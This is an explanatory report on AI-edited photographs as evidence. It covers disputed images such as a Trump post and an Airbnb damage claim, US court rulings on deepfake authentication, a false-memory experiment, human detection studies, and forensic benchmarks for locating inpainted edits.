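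Madsen (2026), in *Trump delte manipuleret billede*, a report for the Danish newspaper B.T., compared the picture with an AFP photograph and found that, besides the grimace, one of Trump's gloves was missing and the bomber, Xi and parts of the background looked different. The military display behind the two men had become a row of "strange, alien-like figures", according to Olmsted (2026), in *Trump Edits Melania Out of Weird AI Photo*.

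Most of the attention went to a woman standing behind Trump. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene* identified her as Natalie Harp, a close aide. Olmsted's updated article names Monica Crowley, the US chief of protocol, who had shared pictures of herself at the ceremony. Crowley's face and clothes look different in the posted version. *Donald Trump Posts Doctored Photo* (Abravanel, 2026), in the celebrity magazine OK!, describes Crowley's hair blowing across her face in the original, while the woman in Trump's picture is younger and her hair is perfectly still.

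Many people concluded that someone had replaced Crowley with Harp. The only evidence for this is a resemblance, and full regeneration of the image would explain the new face at least as well, because a model redrawing a face half hidden by hair has to invent the hidden features. The missing glove and the odd figures also suggest that the model redrew the whole scene, since it is hard to see why anyone would ask for those changes.

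It is also uncertain whether anyone erased the two first ladies. Video shows Melania Trump and Peng Liyuan with their husbands, but Olmsted acknowledges that they may be hidden from view in the picture.

The comparison is less exact than in Levy Armstrong's case because reports disagree about the source. Abravanel credits a Getty photographer, while AFP says its own photograph and those of other agencies seem to fit the posted picture. Photographs taken from different positions won't line up in an overlay. The source hardly matters for judging Trump's expression, since live video also recorded the grimace.

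Neither Trump nor the White House had commented by September 25, according to The Jerusalem Post, and Madsen reported that nobody knew who had made the changes. On September 28, fact-checkers at Spain's public broadcaster concluded that the picture had been manipulated with AI (Artuch, 2026, *Trump vuelve a publicar una imagen falsa editada con IA*). The White House had been quicker to respond earlier that month, when AI-generated images of Trump kissing Harp spread online. It told the Washington Post, "This is clearly a fake photo," and blamed the Democrats (Nover and Waldvogel, 2026, *REVEALED*).

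## Photographs offered as proof: an Airbnb damage claim and an Iowa criminal trial

In 2025 an Airbnb host in Manhattan claimed that a guest had done more than $16,000 (£12,000) of damage to his apartment, and sent the company photographs as proof. The guest, an academic based in London, had booked the apartment for two and a half months but left after seven weeks because she felt unsafe in the area, according to Fox Business' *Airbnb apologizes after 'superhost' allegedly used AI-doctored photos to claim $16K*. The host said she had broken a robot vacuum and a microwave, ruined a mattress, damaged a couch and cracked a coffee table. VICE's *Airbnb Host Accused of Using AI to Fake $16K in Damage* reports that Airbnb initially sided with him.

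The guest denied all of it. She noticed that the cracks in the coffee table looked slightly different in two of the host's photographs, and told The Guardian that such differences were "simply not possible in genuine, unedited photographs of the same object". Airbnb later apologized and refunded her $5,730 (£4,300), according to PetaPixel's *Airbnb Host Allegedly Edited Images to Make False Damages Claim Against Guest* (2025).

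### Comparing two pictures of one table

Hany Farid had an original to compare with the photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, but nobody had an undamaged original to compare with the host's pictures. The guest compared the host's pictures with each other instead. This can work well against generative edits, because a tool asked to add the same crack to two photographs will draw it differently in each.

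Two honest photographs of a cracked table can also look different. The camera moves, a reflection hides part of a crack, or the crack spreads between one shot and the next. It can't close up again or move to another part of the table, though, and an examiner can test for that. When a camera moves around a flat surface, a point at (x, y) in one photograph appears in the other at:

x′ = (ax + by + c) / (gx + hy + 1)

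y′ = (dx + ey + f) / (gx + hy + 1)

The eight numbers a to h are the same for every point on the tabletop. Each corner of the table gives two equations, so the four corners are enough to find all eight. The examiner can then calculate where every crack in the first photograph should appear in the second. Small mismatches may come from the lens or the thickness of the glass, but a crack that lands several centimeters away needs another explanation.

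A careful forger could use the same formula to copy one crack into both pictures. Submitting only one picture of the table would have been even easier, and would have left the guest with nothing to compare.

Sources differ in how certain they are about the forgery. PetaPixel writes that the host "allegedly" manipulated the pictures, while Which?'s *How your holiday rental could charge you £500 for damages* states as fact that he used AI. The host did not respond to questions, according to VICE. The refund shows that Airbnb no longer stood by its decision, but a company can give a refund without finding out who altered a picture or with what tool. The mismatch concerned the table, but the host had also claimed for several other things.

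An insurer that receives a photograph of a damaged table has less to compare it with than this guest, who had lived with the real table for seven weeks. The insurer can ask for more pictures from angles it chooses or send someone to look, which makes sense for a car or a flooded kitchen. A retailer has good reason to accept a picture of a broken mug, because a visit would cost more than the refund.

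Counts of claims with edited photographs include only those that somebody caught, so a rise may mean that more people are cheating or that a company has started checking. A firm that sells detection software also benefits from reporting a high count.

Which? suggests photographing a holiday rental on arrival and departure, as it says most people do with a rental car. Photos of the intact table, taken the day she left, would have given this guest the comparison she lacked, although the host could then have accused her of editing them.

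### What a court asks before a jury sees a photograph

Airbnb decided the dispute itself and then reversed its decision, but a court has to apply a published rule. Iowa Rule of Evidence 5.901 requires whoever offers a photograph to authenticate it by producing enough evidence to support a finding that it is what they claim it is. Hruska (2026), in the Drake Law Review, notes that this burden is not high. Federal Rule of Evidence 901 sets the same test for federal courts.

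The judge can admit the photograph if a reasonable juror could believe it is genuine, even if the judge is not convinced. The jury then sees the photograph, hears the arguments against it and decides how far to trust it.

The wording also makes authentication depend on what the photograph is claimed to show. With the passing man erased, the street photograph could still be authenticated as a picture of the dent in the hatchback's door, but not as a picture of everyone who was on the street.

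Iowa has declined to set a stricter test for admitting recordings. In Talley, a murder case, the defendant wanted the court to judge an altered recording by a technical checklist from *United States v. McMillan*, a 1974 federal decision, which includes whether anyone has made changes, additions or deletions. The Iowa Court of Appeals (2024) replied that Iowa had already declined to adopt the checklist in 1978. Iowa's judges ask whether a recording is accurate and trustworthy, and the opinion quotes an earlier ruling that "the foundational bar is low". An alteration therefore doesn't automatically keep a recording out. Appeals judges also give the trial judge wide latitude in deciding whether the foundation was sufficient, according to the copy of the opinion published by Iowa Courts, so a party who loses this argument at trial will struggle to win it on appeal.

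A second set of rules, which lawyers call the best-evidence rule, covers copies. Anyone who wants to prove what a photograph shows must produce the original, though the exceptions matter more in practice. Rule 5.1003, in the official rules published by the Iowa Legislature (2022), generally allows a duplicate unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity. Rule 5.1004 allows other evidence of the contents in some situations, such as when the original is lost and the party offering the evidence did not destroy it in bad faith.

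The Iowa Supreme Court's decision in *State of Iowa vs. Terence Edward Manning Jr* (2025) shows how forgiving these rules can be. A QuikTrip convenience store had surveillance video relevant to an assault case, but it sent the police footage with the wrong time stamps, and the detective noticed too late to get the right part. Only a police officer's body-camera recording of the video survived, according to the opinion as published by FindLaw. Manning objected to its authenticity and the use of a copy. The court upheld his conviction in an opinion that every justice joined.

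That result is sensible if the alternative is losing good evidence over a store's clerical error. But filming a screen, or taking a screenshot of an edited photograph, destroys most of what a forensic examiner would look for, including the fine grain from the sensor and any data attached to the file. A rule that allows copies will therefore also admit copies in which nobody can detect an edit.

### State v. Amyda

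On October 9, 2026, the Iowa Supreme Court ruled on a defendant's suggestion that the video used against him might be a deepfake. The same rules apply to photographs offered as evidence.

A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognized her bedroom, her clothes, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the man's hand, and identified him as Max Amyda (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*). The police never recovered the device that recorded the video and could not trace the file's history. Prosecutors charged Amyda with sexual abuse in the third degree.

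Amyda's lawyer asked the trial judge to exclude the video on two grounds:

- **No suitable witness.** Nobody who saw the events, and nobody who could explain how the recording came about, was going to testify.
- **Only a copy.** The original was missing, and current AI can produce convincing fabrications, so the lawyer argued that its authenticity was in doubt.

The judge admitted the video, and a jury convicted the defendant. The Iowa Supreme Court unanimously affirmed the conviction in an opinion by Justice Mansfield, according to the appeals blog On Brief.

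On the first ground, the court held that circumstantial evidence, such as a recording's distinctive features together with the circumstances around it, can authenticate the recording even without a witness who saw the event or operated the camera. In this case, the victim was asleep and the suspect was holding the camera. If the law required such a witness, the better an abuser hid his crime, the harder it would be to use his own recording against him.

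On the second ground, the court acknowledged that convincing AI fabrications are a growing risk. But Amyda's lawyer had cited only well-known deepfakes elsewhere and offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. The court called the argument speculation, which does not raise a genuine question about authenticity under Rule 5.1003.

This reasoning is sound. Deepfake software exists whether a given video is real or forged, so its existence can't help anyone tell the two apart. If it were enough to exclude this recording, it would be enough to exclude every recording. Evidence about a particular file can help. A hand with the tattoo on the wrong side, or furniture that the victim had thrown out months earlier, would be much more likely in a forgery than in a real video.

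The ruling still leaves a truthful defendant at some disadvantage. Evidence of manipulation would most likely be in the device and the file's history, but neither side had them in this case, so he has to raise doubts about the recording without the material that would best support them. He could hire an expert to examine the copy, compare the tattoo closely with his own, or show that he was somewhere else, and he can make all the same arguments to the jury. Some of this costs money that many defendants don't have.

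### If someone removes a single object

Amyda's argument was about complete fabrication. Suppose instead that the owner of the hatchback sues a driver who hit her car, and the driver responds that the car was parked illegally. The owner offers the street photograph as evidence, but someone has removed a no-parking sign from it.

The owner of the shop behind the car testifies that he recognizes his window and the clock in it, and that he remembers the blue car, the dent and that it had rained. Everything he says is true, and an Iowa judge would very probably admit the photograph because of it. He doesn't notice that the sign is missing from the photograph, because he has walked past it every morning for nine years and no longer pays attention to it.

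People are good at confirming that things in a picture are familiar. To notice that an object has been removed, the witness has to remember it without any prompt from the picture. Each detail he correctly confirms also makes him more convincing about the whole photograph, even though none of his testimony concerns the piece of sidewalk where the sign used to be.

In *Amyda*, the testimony bore more directly on the dispute. The man's identity was one of the disputed facts, and the victim recognized the tattoo on his hand. With any photograph, a judge or opposing lawyer can ask whether the witness remembers the part that matters or only the rest. In the parking case, the lawyer could ask the shopkeeper whether there was a sign on that stretch of curb. But the lawyer would first need to suspect that something had been removed from the photograph, and a good removal gives no hint that it happened.

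The rule on duplicates helps only someone who already has a reason for suspicion. The law treats a copy as a duplicate if it accurately reproduces the original, and a picture with a missing sign does not accurately reproduce what the camera recorded. In principle the driver could object that it isn't a duplicate at all. To make that objection stick he needs evidence about this photograph, such as:

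- another picture of the street from the same week
- the city's record of where it put up signs
- a note in the file that an editing app saved it

With any of these, the judge could refuse the copy and require the original. Google Photos and Apple Photos often keep the original in the user's library, so the owner may be able to produce it. Without any of these, the driver is in Amyda's position and can only point out that software can remove signs.

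### A stricter answer in New York

In *Matter of M.S.*, eight months before *Amyda*, New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, excluded recordings from a hacked security camera. A Family Court had relied largely on them when it found that a mother had failed to protect her daughter from abuse, according to Pryor Cashman's *New York Court of Appeals Gives Lawyers Powerful Arguments*. An intermediate court agreed in 2024, reasoning that doubts about the recordings affected how much weight they deserved but were no reason to exclude them. The Court of Appeals reversed that decision on February 17, 2026, by four votes to three.

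The majority mentioned the bizarre way the clips had come to light and the long time between their creation and their recovery. According to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *New York's Highest Court Grapples with Video Evidence*, the majority also thought it was no longer enough for a clip to show a particular place accurately, because the spread of deepfakes has made it riskier to authenticate a video by matching its details to what a witness knows.

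The shopkeeper's testimony is this kind of matching. A New York judge might therefore want more evidence before admitting the parking photograph, especially if it had been found in unusual circumstances. The judge would also want more evidence from an owner whose photograph was unedited.

The two courts are closer than their results suggest. The New York majority relied on several circumstances together, and the Iowa victim recognized her own body and a man's tattoo as well as a room. They differ on who should bear the risk when a recording's authenticity is uncertain. Under *Amyda*, the prevalence of deepfakes doesn't count against a recording until someone produces evidence about that recording, whereas in *M.S.* it made an already doubtful recording harder to admit. Three of the seven New York judges disagreed with the outcome.

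### False exhibits in a California housing case

Some forged exhibits reach courts. *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* was a landlord-tenant case in Alameda County, California, in which the plaintiffs had no lawyer. A 2026 court opinion published by FindLaw describes the case as apparently among the first in which a trial court faced deepfake video evidence. The case also involved altered photographs.

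In March 2025 the plaintiffs asked Judge Victoria Kolakowski to rule in their favor without a trial. She suspected that nine of their exhibits were altered or AI-generated. Two were videos of a supposed witness, Geri Haas, who spoke in a monotone with mouth movements that did not match the words. A third video appeared to show the real Haas, and Kolakowski concluded that the person in the first two was someone else, according to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025).

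Exhibit 7 included stills from a Ring home security camera showing a man. Kolakowski found that somebody had stitched him into the scene, based on his mismatched lighting, contrast and sharpness. He was also in color, while the background was in black and white. She didn't attribute this exhibit to generative AI, and it looks more like cutting and pasting. A current generative tool asked to add a man to the same black-and-white still would most likely have drawn him in gray.

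Kolakowski also examined the files' metadata, which contained things a camera doesn't normally write there, such as a copyright claim. She suspected that someone with editing access had added them later. According to the metadata, an iPhone 6 Plus had recorded one of the Haas videos. She pointed out that Apple's AI features need a much newer phone, and found the plaintiffs' explanation unbelievable. This is the weakest part of her reasoning, and much weaker evidence than the comparison with the real Haas, because anyone can make a video with another company's tool and give the file whatever metadata they like.

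Kolakowski found that five of the nine exhibits were AI products or had been materially altered. She remained suspicious of the other four but could not settle whether they were real, writing that the court "does not have the time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them. Berman quotes this passage in an article for EDRM, an organization concerned with electronic evidence.

On September 9, 2025, the judge dismissed the whole case with prejudice, so the plaintiffs can't bring it again. She thought excluding only the proven fakes would be too weak a penalty, because she or the other side might miss others. She decided not to refer the plaintiffs for prosecution, which she called too severe and not sufficiently remedial. A later ruling upheld the dismissal, according to Mealey's *Judge Terminates Case Of Pro Se Plaintiffs She Says Submitted AI-Altered Evidence* (2025).

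### Two proposed federal rules

Some lawyers doubt that the existing rules are adequate. *Navigating Deepfake Challenges* (2024) warned that North Dakota's versions of Rules 901 and 902 might be in jeopardy. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has worked on two proposals, only one of which is directly about forged pictures.

Proposed Rule 901(c) would apply when a party says that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item of evidence. That party would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. If it did, whoever offered the item would have to convince the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. The committee kept this draft in reserve in case deepfakes became a serious problem in the courts, rather than publishing it for comment in 2025.

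Under proposed Rule 707, if a party offered a machine's conclusion in place of expert testimony, with no expert to explain it, the conclusion would have to pass the reliability test that Rule 702 sets for experts. The committee published this proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Even if it receives every approval it needs, it could not take effect before December 2027 on the normal timetable.

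| Rule | What the party offering the photograph must show | What the challenger must show |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa 5.901 | Enough for a reasonable juror to find it genuine | Nothing at first |
| Iowa 5.1003, for a copy | That it is a duplicate | A genuine question about this photograph |
| Proposed federal 901(c) | After a successful challenge, that it is more likely than not authentic | Enough to support a finding that generative AI fabricated all or part of it |
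| Proposed federal 707 | That the software's conclusion is reliable | Nothing specific to forgery |

Rule 901(c) would apply to the photograph with the missing sign because it covers partial fabrication. It would not help the driver discover the removal, but once he had evidence of it, the owner would have to persuade the judge that the photograph was authentic, rather than only give the jury enough evidence to find that it was. The rule also depends on the editing tool, so it would not apply if the owner had covered the sign with the Clone Stamp, although the effect on the evidence would be the same.

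Rule 707 usually wouldn't apply to an edited photograph, because a photograph offered as a record of a scene isn't a machine's opinion. It could apply if someone sharpened a blurred license plate with AI and offered the result to prove the number, because the digits would in effect be a machine's opinion, much like the lettering on the Auckland guitar. The rule would more clearly cover a detector's score offered as proof that a photograph is fake.

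### When someone calls a real picture fake

People caught on camera can now claim that the footage is fake, and the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit they get from this the liar's dividend. The defense in *Amyda* tried this and failed at every level. It never showed that anything was wrong with the video, and the victim described her own room and body in detail.

*M.S.* is more troubling for anyone who worries about losing real evidence. The court found that nobody had done enough to dispel the doubts about the recordings, but it did not find that they were false. The decision leaves open whether they were genuine. If they were, the case lost most of the evidence that a child had gone unprotected, and if they were fabricated, a mother had lost in two courts because of them.

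The evidence for the opposite danger, that courts accept false pictures, is firmer in one way, because Kolakowski made findings about particular exhibits and Airbnb first accepted photographs that it later declined to vouch for. But Kolakowski caught the forgeries, and Airbnb isn't a court. A forged photograph that fooled a judge and jury would appear in the record as an ordinary exhibit, so the number of known cases is a poor guide to how often this happens.

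Automatic detectors are too unreliable to settle these disputes. More useful evidence usually comes from outside the picture, such as a second photograph or a witness who remembers the disputed detail. A camera that digitally signs its files at capture could help prove where a picture came from, but only if the photographer hands over the file, which the person who filmed the video in *Amyda* had good reason not to do.

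## The experiment in which edited photographs created false memories

A witness to a scene can expose an edited photograph of it, unless seeing the photograph has changed the witness's memory. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested whether AI edits can have that effect in *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024). The team came mostly from the MIT Media Lab and included Elizabeth Loftus, the psychologist who pioneered research on false memory. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. The published version appeared in April 2025 at CHI, a conference on how people use computers.

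### What the participants saw

The participants were 200 adults living in the United States, aged 20 to 73. Each of them looked through 24 photographs in two minutes, or about five seconds per picture, and then played Pac-Man for two minutes. After the game they saw a second set, which differed between four randomly assigned groups of 50:

- the same photographs again, as a control
- the same photographs, 12 of them with AI edits
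- five-second AI videos made from the unedited photographs
- five-second AI videos made from the edited set

The researchers used Photoshop's AI tools to change a woman's expression and a runner's ethnicity, add a military vehicle and a stop sign, remove signs of melting ice, and alter the time of day. The other 12 pictures had no such edits in any group. Memory for them was similar across the groups, so the groups were probably comparable to begin with.

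Participants had some notice that the second set was different. The consent form mentioned possible deception, and each picture in that set was labelled "AI-enhanced". But nobody told them what had changed, and the instructions led them to expect questions about a photo filter. All four groups saw the label, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

The memory test had 24 questions, one for each photograph in the first set. Each question came with a copy of the picture in which the researchers had covered the relevant detail. For a wedding photograph, for instance, the researchers asked participants whether they remembered the bride smiling in the original. Participants could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers counted every wrong answer as a false memory.

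### One wrong detail in eight

These are the averages for the 12 pictures that the researchers edited, or could have edited:

| Second set | False memories, out of 12 | Correct answers, out of 12 | Confidence in false memories, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited photographs | 2.3 | 7.9 | 4.5 |
| AI videos of unedited photographs | 2.8 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| AI-edited photographs | 3.8 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
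| AI videos of edited photographs | 4.6 | 5.3 | 5.4 |

People in the control group got 2.3 details wrong without seeing any edits, so many of these "false memories" are ordinary mistakes. People who saw the edited photographs got 1.5 more details wrong, or about one in eight of all the details. Correct answers fell by almost exactly the same amount and "unsure" answers stayed about the same, so on average the edits made people wrong more often without making them more doubtful.

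The evidence on confidence is weaker. Confidence rose from 4.5 to 5.0 among people who saw edited photographs, but only the videos of edited photographs produced a significant increase over the control group. In their discussion, Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that edited images gave people a "misplaced sense of certainty", which their data support for the videos but not clearly for the still pictures. The videos also produced the most false memories, but the paper doesn't list the difference between them and the edited stills (4.6 against 3.8) among its significant differences.

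The kind of edit may matter too. With still pictures, false memories about people rose from 19% to 42% of answers, those about surroundings from 10% to 25%, and those about objects from 16% to 21%. The smaller increase for objects is mildly reassuring, since removing objects is the edit that phone apps advertise most. But this was an exploratory comparison that split 12 pictures three ways, so a single unusually memorable object, such as a stop sign, could have affected the result. Younger people were slightly more likely to report false memories. Neither familiarity with AI filters nor distrust of the media and official information made a significant difference.

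### What the comparison leaves open

The control group saw the correct details twice, while everyone who saw edited photographs saw the correct details only once, so some of the gap between the groups may come from the control group's second look at the originals. A group that saw the second set with the crucial details covered would have separated the effect of the edits from the effect of the second look.

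A wrong answer also doesn't prove that a memory changed. Someone who looked at a street scene for five seconds may never have noticed whether it contained a military vehicle. If the edited version showed one, the person could reasonably assume it had been there all along. A witness who makes this assumption is as wrong as one whose memory has changed, but a witness who paid close attention at the time should be less likely to make it.

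The procedure took minutes, and the pictures showed events the participants had not experienced. A wedding guest, by contrast, remembers the conversations and the weather as well as the bride's face, which may offer some protection against an edited picture. But the guest's memory fades over the years, while the edited picture stays on their phone, where they may look at it many times. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger.

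Older research shows that memories of one's own life are also vulnerable. Psychologists had doctored photographs by hand for years to suggest events that never happened, such as a ride in a hot-air balloon. In one study that Pataranutaporn and colleagues summarize, half the participants formed a complete or partial false memory after seeing a fake photograph from their childhood. They also did guided imagery exercises over three interviews, so the false memories can't be attributed to the photograph alone.

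People can form false memories without seeing a doctored picture. In Loftus's "Lost in the Mall" experiment, a quarter of the participants came to remember being lost in a shopping mall as children, and a larger replication found 35%. TweakTown's *Scientists prove they can implant false memories into people with AI-generated deepfakes* describes a study of 436 people that used written descriptions as well as deepfake clips of invented scenes from famous films. An edited photograph is one more way to mislead a witness, alongside leading questions and other people's stories, and it is particularly dangerous because the person showing it may believe it is real.

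*AI-generated media and the erosion of trust in legal settings* (2025), a review of psychological research and legal cases, says that no research directly examines whether generative AI can distort memory or elicit false confessions. The claim about memory is too strong, because the CHI paper had come out seven months earlier. However, the experiment in that paper didn't involve confessions or a witness to a real event.

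### A witness who has seen the edited picture

Applying these results to a court case is therefore an inference. The shopkeeper, for example, didn't notice that the no-parking sign was missing from the photograph of the hatchback. If the results apply to him, he might also start to remember the curb without a sign after a lawyer shows him the picture. When the other side asks about the sign, he would say in good faith that there wasn't one. A jury would take his testimony as independent support for the photograph, although his memory had come from it.

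A lawyer could reduce this risk by asking him to describe or sketch the curb before showing him any picture, and by recording how sure he is. The wrongful conviction of Steve Titus for rape in 1980 shows why the first answer matters. According to Pataranutaporn and colleagues, the victim picked Titus out of a photo lineup with low confidence. She was more confident by the trial, after suggestive identification procedures and more information from the police. Nobody had edited a photograph in that case, but an edited one could push a hesitant witness in the same way.

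### Whether people notice an edit

A viewer who spots an edit can at least be suspicious of the picture. Nebioglu and colleagues tested whether people can spot edits by asking 153 people from ten countries to judge 20 pictures each as real or AI-edited. Participants saw the pictures one at a time, with no time limit. Some of the edited pictures were fully regenerated, and others were spliced but contained the same kind of generated content.

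Participants were right about 71.6% of the real photographs, 63.8% of the fully regenerated edits and 56.2% of the spliced ones. They did better on the spliced edits than the researchers suggest in describing that result as close to guessing. Participants wrongly called 28.4% of the real photographs edited. Someone who said "edited" that often without looking at the pictures would have caught 28.4% of the spliced edits, about half as many as the participants caught.

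That is still too little for most practical purposes. If an insurer received 1,000 photographs, 50 of them with spliced edits, reviewers who performed like these participants would flag 28 of the 50, along with 270 of the 950 genuine ones. About nine in ten of the photographs they flagged would be genuine.

Spliced edits were harder to notice mainly when the picture contained faces. Full regeneration can distort a face outside the mask, and people are good at noticing when a face looks wrong. When the edit was elsewhere in a portrait, people caught 70.6% of the regenerated versions and 55.1% of the spliced ones. For indoor scenes without faces, the figures were 57.9% and 57.3%, so splicing made no real difference. This clue is therefore unlikely to help someone looking at a picture of a damaged table. The edits came from older generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.4, and people would probably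 do worse with current ones.

### Finding the altered part

People find it easier to suspect a picture than to say what is wrong with it. In a test reported in *SAGI* (Giakoumoglou, 2025), 42 people judged 1,000 pictures between them, half of which had been inpainted. Participants also had to draw boxes around the parts they suspected, according to an earlier version of the paper, *A Large-scale AI-generated Image Inpainting Benchmark* (Giakoumoglou, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2025).

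The researchers scored each answer by dividing the area where the drawn and correct boxes overlapped by the total area they covered, so a perfect match scored 100%. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by half their width, they share 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000, for a score of 33%.

| Pictures | Recognized as inpainted | Average overlap score |
|---|---|---|
| All inpainted pictures | 54.9% | 26.4% |
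| Those sorted as deceiving | 35.2% | 12.7% |
| Those sorted as not deceiving | 73.7% | 39.9% |

OpenAI's GPT-4o had sorted the pictures in advance by comparing each with its original. The deceiving ones were meant to be hard to detect, so 35.2% is not a typical detection rate. It may still be a fair guide to how often people would detect a careful forger's work, because a forger can also generate several versions and keep the best.

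The low overlap scores matter in a dispute about evidence because the driver in the parking case would need to point to the empty stretch of curb. Most people in this test could not have pointed to the edited area in the harder pictures.

Inpainted pictures were also among the hardest in Microsoft's "Real or Not" quiz. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analyzed about 287,000 answers from 12,500 people who played in early August 2024 (*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, 2025). Players were right 62% of the time overall. Among the AI pictures, they scored below 50% only on inpaintings and on faces from an older type of generator called a GAN.

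Software made the inpaintings by picking an object at random, describing it, and generating a replacement from the description. A chair would therefore tend to become another chair, which gives viewers little reason to be suspicious but also changes little that the photograph might be used to prove. The quiz results aren't a reliable way to rank the methods, because the team didn't balance the difficulty of the pictures across them.

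Only three pictures in the quiz had a success rate below 20%, and all three were real photographs. The lowest rate was 12.6%, for a photograph of American troops in Afghanistan beside a helicopter whose rotor blades look frozen because of the camera's fast shutter.

### Why tests with wholly generated pictures differ

Most research on spotting AI pictures uses images that a model generated from scratch, and the results depend heavily on which images the researchers choose. Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* (2025) reports that people judged about five out of six images correctly. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) selected the most realistic fakes and found an accuracy of only 54% for portraits.

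Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, used pictures closer to those in this report's disputes, including dented cars, spoiled food and broken electronics. The 136 participants, who had no forensic training, were right 64.8% of the time. They caught 48.5% of the images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image and 51.0% of those from Flux-2-Max, the two strongest generators. They also mistook 38% of the real photographs of car damage and 51% of the real receipts for fakes, sometimes because of ordinary creases in the receipts.

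These figures don't carry over directly to edited photographs. A mistake can turn up anywhere in a wholly generated picture, but a spliced edit is genuine everywhere outside the mask, and the typical mask in the collection that Nebioglu and colleagues used covered about 4% of the picture. Participants in *Human vs. AI* (2024) often gave their "general impression" as the main reason for a judgment. That works poorly on a spliced edit, because most of the picture came from a camera.

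Common sense is also less useful for spotting an edited photograph than a generated picture. One participant tested by Tan and colleagues rejected a generated picture of burnt toast because nobody would serve it with fresh tomatoes. But if someone adds a crack to a photograph of a real coffee table, the room around it still makes sense.

In other ways an edited photograph can be easier to detect. Viewers can compare the generated part with the genuine parts, for example by checking the direction of the shadows. Someone may also know the real place or object, as the guest in the Airbnb dispute knew the table after seven weeks with it, whereas people in these detection tests had only the picture.

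## What two forensic benchmarks show about detecting edits

Like the people in those tests, forensic software works only from the picture, but it can measure traces too faint for anyone to see. In 2026, two research teams published large tests of such software, using photographs they had altered with inpainting tools. One mainly tested whether the software could mark the altered area, and the other tested whether it could detect that a picture contained anything AI-made. In both tests, the results depended heavily on whether the edits were spliced or fully regenerated.

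### Traces an edit can leave

If someone splices a dent into the photograph of the hatchback, the camera's sensor noise stops at the edge of the dent. Software can look for an area where the noise doesn't match the rest of the picture, even without the camera for comparison. TruFor, one of the strongest programs for locating edits, combines a learned noise signal with the visible content of the picture, as Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos explain.

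JPEG compression leaves another trace. When a phone saves a JPEG, it divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block's brightness with 64 numbers, which measure how strongly certain patterns of light and dark appear in it. To save space, it rounds each number to a multiple of a fixed step. If the step for one of these numbers is 6, the file can hold 0, 6, 12 or 18, but not 7 or 16. A newly generated dent hasn't been through this rounding, so its values can fall anywhere. A program called CAT-Net looks for such differences.

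Saving the edited picture again hides much of the difference. If the new step is 10, both areas now hold only multiples of 10. The values in the older area are still slightly uneven, because 6 and 12 both round to 10, and 18 and 24 both round to 20, but only 30 rounds to 30. An excess of 10s and 20s is therefore a sign of earlier compression, though a fainter one than before the resave.

Other programs look for unnatural transitions along the border of an edit, such as a line where grainy pavement meets slightly smoother pavement.

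Generators leave traces of their own. Stable Diffusion's decoder, for example, can remove fine grain and add a faint, regular pattern. Synthetic image detection relies largely on traces like these.

### How TGIF2 scores a program

Mareen and colleagues built their TGIF2 benchmark, published in March 2026, by making 271,788 edits to 3,124 photographs from a public collection. They used six generators: Adobe Firefly in Photoshop, Stable Diffusion 2, its successor SDXL, and three versions of FLUX.1. In most of the edits, the generator replaced an object with another of the same kind, such as a cat with a different cat. In the rest, it filled a randomly placed rectangle without a prompt.

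The researchers saved both spliced and fully regenerated versions where they could. Photoshop produced only spliced edits. SDXL discolored the whole picture so badly that a pasted patch would have been obvious, so they kept only its regenerated versions.

They then ran eight localization programs on a set of test pictures and compared the areas each program marked with the true masks. Suppose an edit covers 10,000 pixels and a program marks 8,000, of which 6,000 lie inside the edit. Its precision, the share of marked pixels that really belong to the edit, is 6,000 / 8,000 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of the edit that it marked, is 6,000 / 10,000 = 0.60. The F1 score combines the two:

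F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 = 0.67

A perfect result scores 1, and a program that marks none of the edited pixels scores 0. Counting correct pixels would be misleading, because if an edit covered 4% of a picture, a program that marked nothing would still get 96% of the pixels right.

The reported averages cover only edited pictures, so they don't show how often a program would mark part of an untouched photograph as edited. Someone wrongly suspected of editing a photograph would want to know that rate.

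### Spliced edits are much easier to locate

| Program | F1 on spliced edits | F1 on fully regenerated edits | F1 on regenerated edits after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.89 | 0.02 | Not retrained |
| TruFor | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| MMFusion | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| Best of the other five | 0.18 | 0.13 | Not retrained |

CAT-Net's 0.89 is impressive. It averaged 83% on the overlap score used in the *SAGI* test, where people averaged 26.4% on a different set of pictures. It also did well on Photoshop's edits, with an F1 of 0.86. But five of the eight programs did poorly even on spliced edits, so a report that "forensic software found nothing" means little unless it names the program.

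All eight detectors failed on fully regenerated edits. CAT-Net relies on a difference in compression history between the dent and the door around it, and regeneration gives both the same history. Regeneration also erases the sensor noise across the whole picture, which removes the noise signal TruFor uses.

On spliced edits from one version of FLUX.1, TruFor did worse when the edit filled a random rectangle than when it replaced an object. Its score fell from 0.73 for objects to 0.58 for rectangles, while CAT-Net's rose from 0.87 to 0.92. Mareen and colleagues conclude that TruFor and MMFusion probably rely partly on objects instead of invisible traces. That could make removals harder for them to detect, because removing the no-parking sign leaves only an empty stretch of curb. Most edits in TGIF2 replace one object with another, so TruFor's average may overstate how well it would find a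 removal.

### Retraining helps with familiar generators

Mareen and colleagues retrained TruFor and MMFusion on fully regenerated edits, which raised TruFor's average score from 0.14 to 0.78. Regeneration therefore leaves some evidence of where an edit is. Software can learn to recognize the difference between the generated area and the area that the model only rebuilt.

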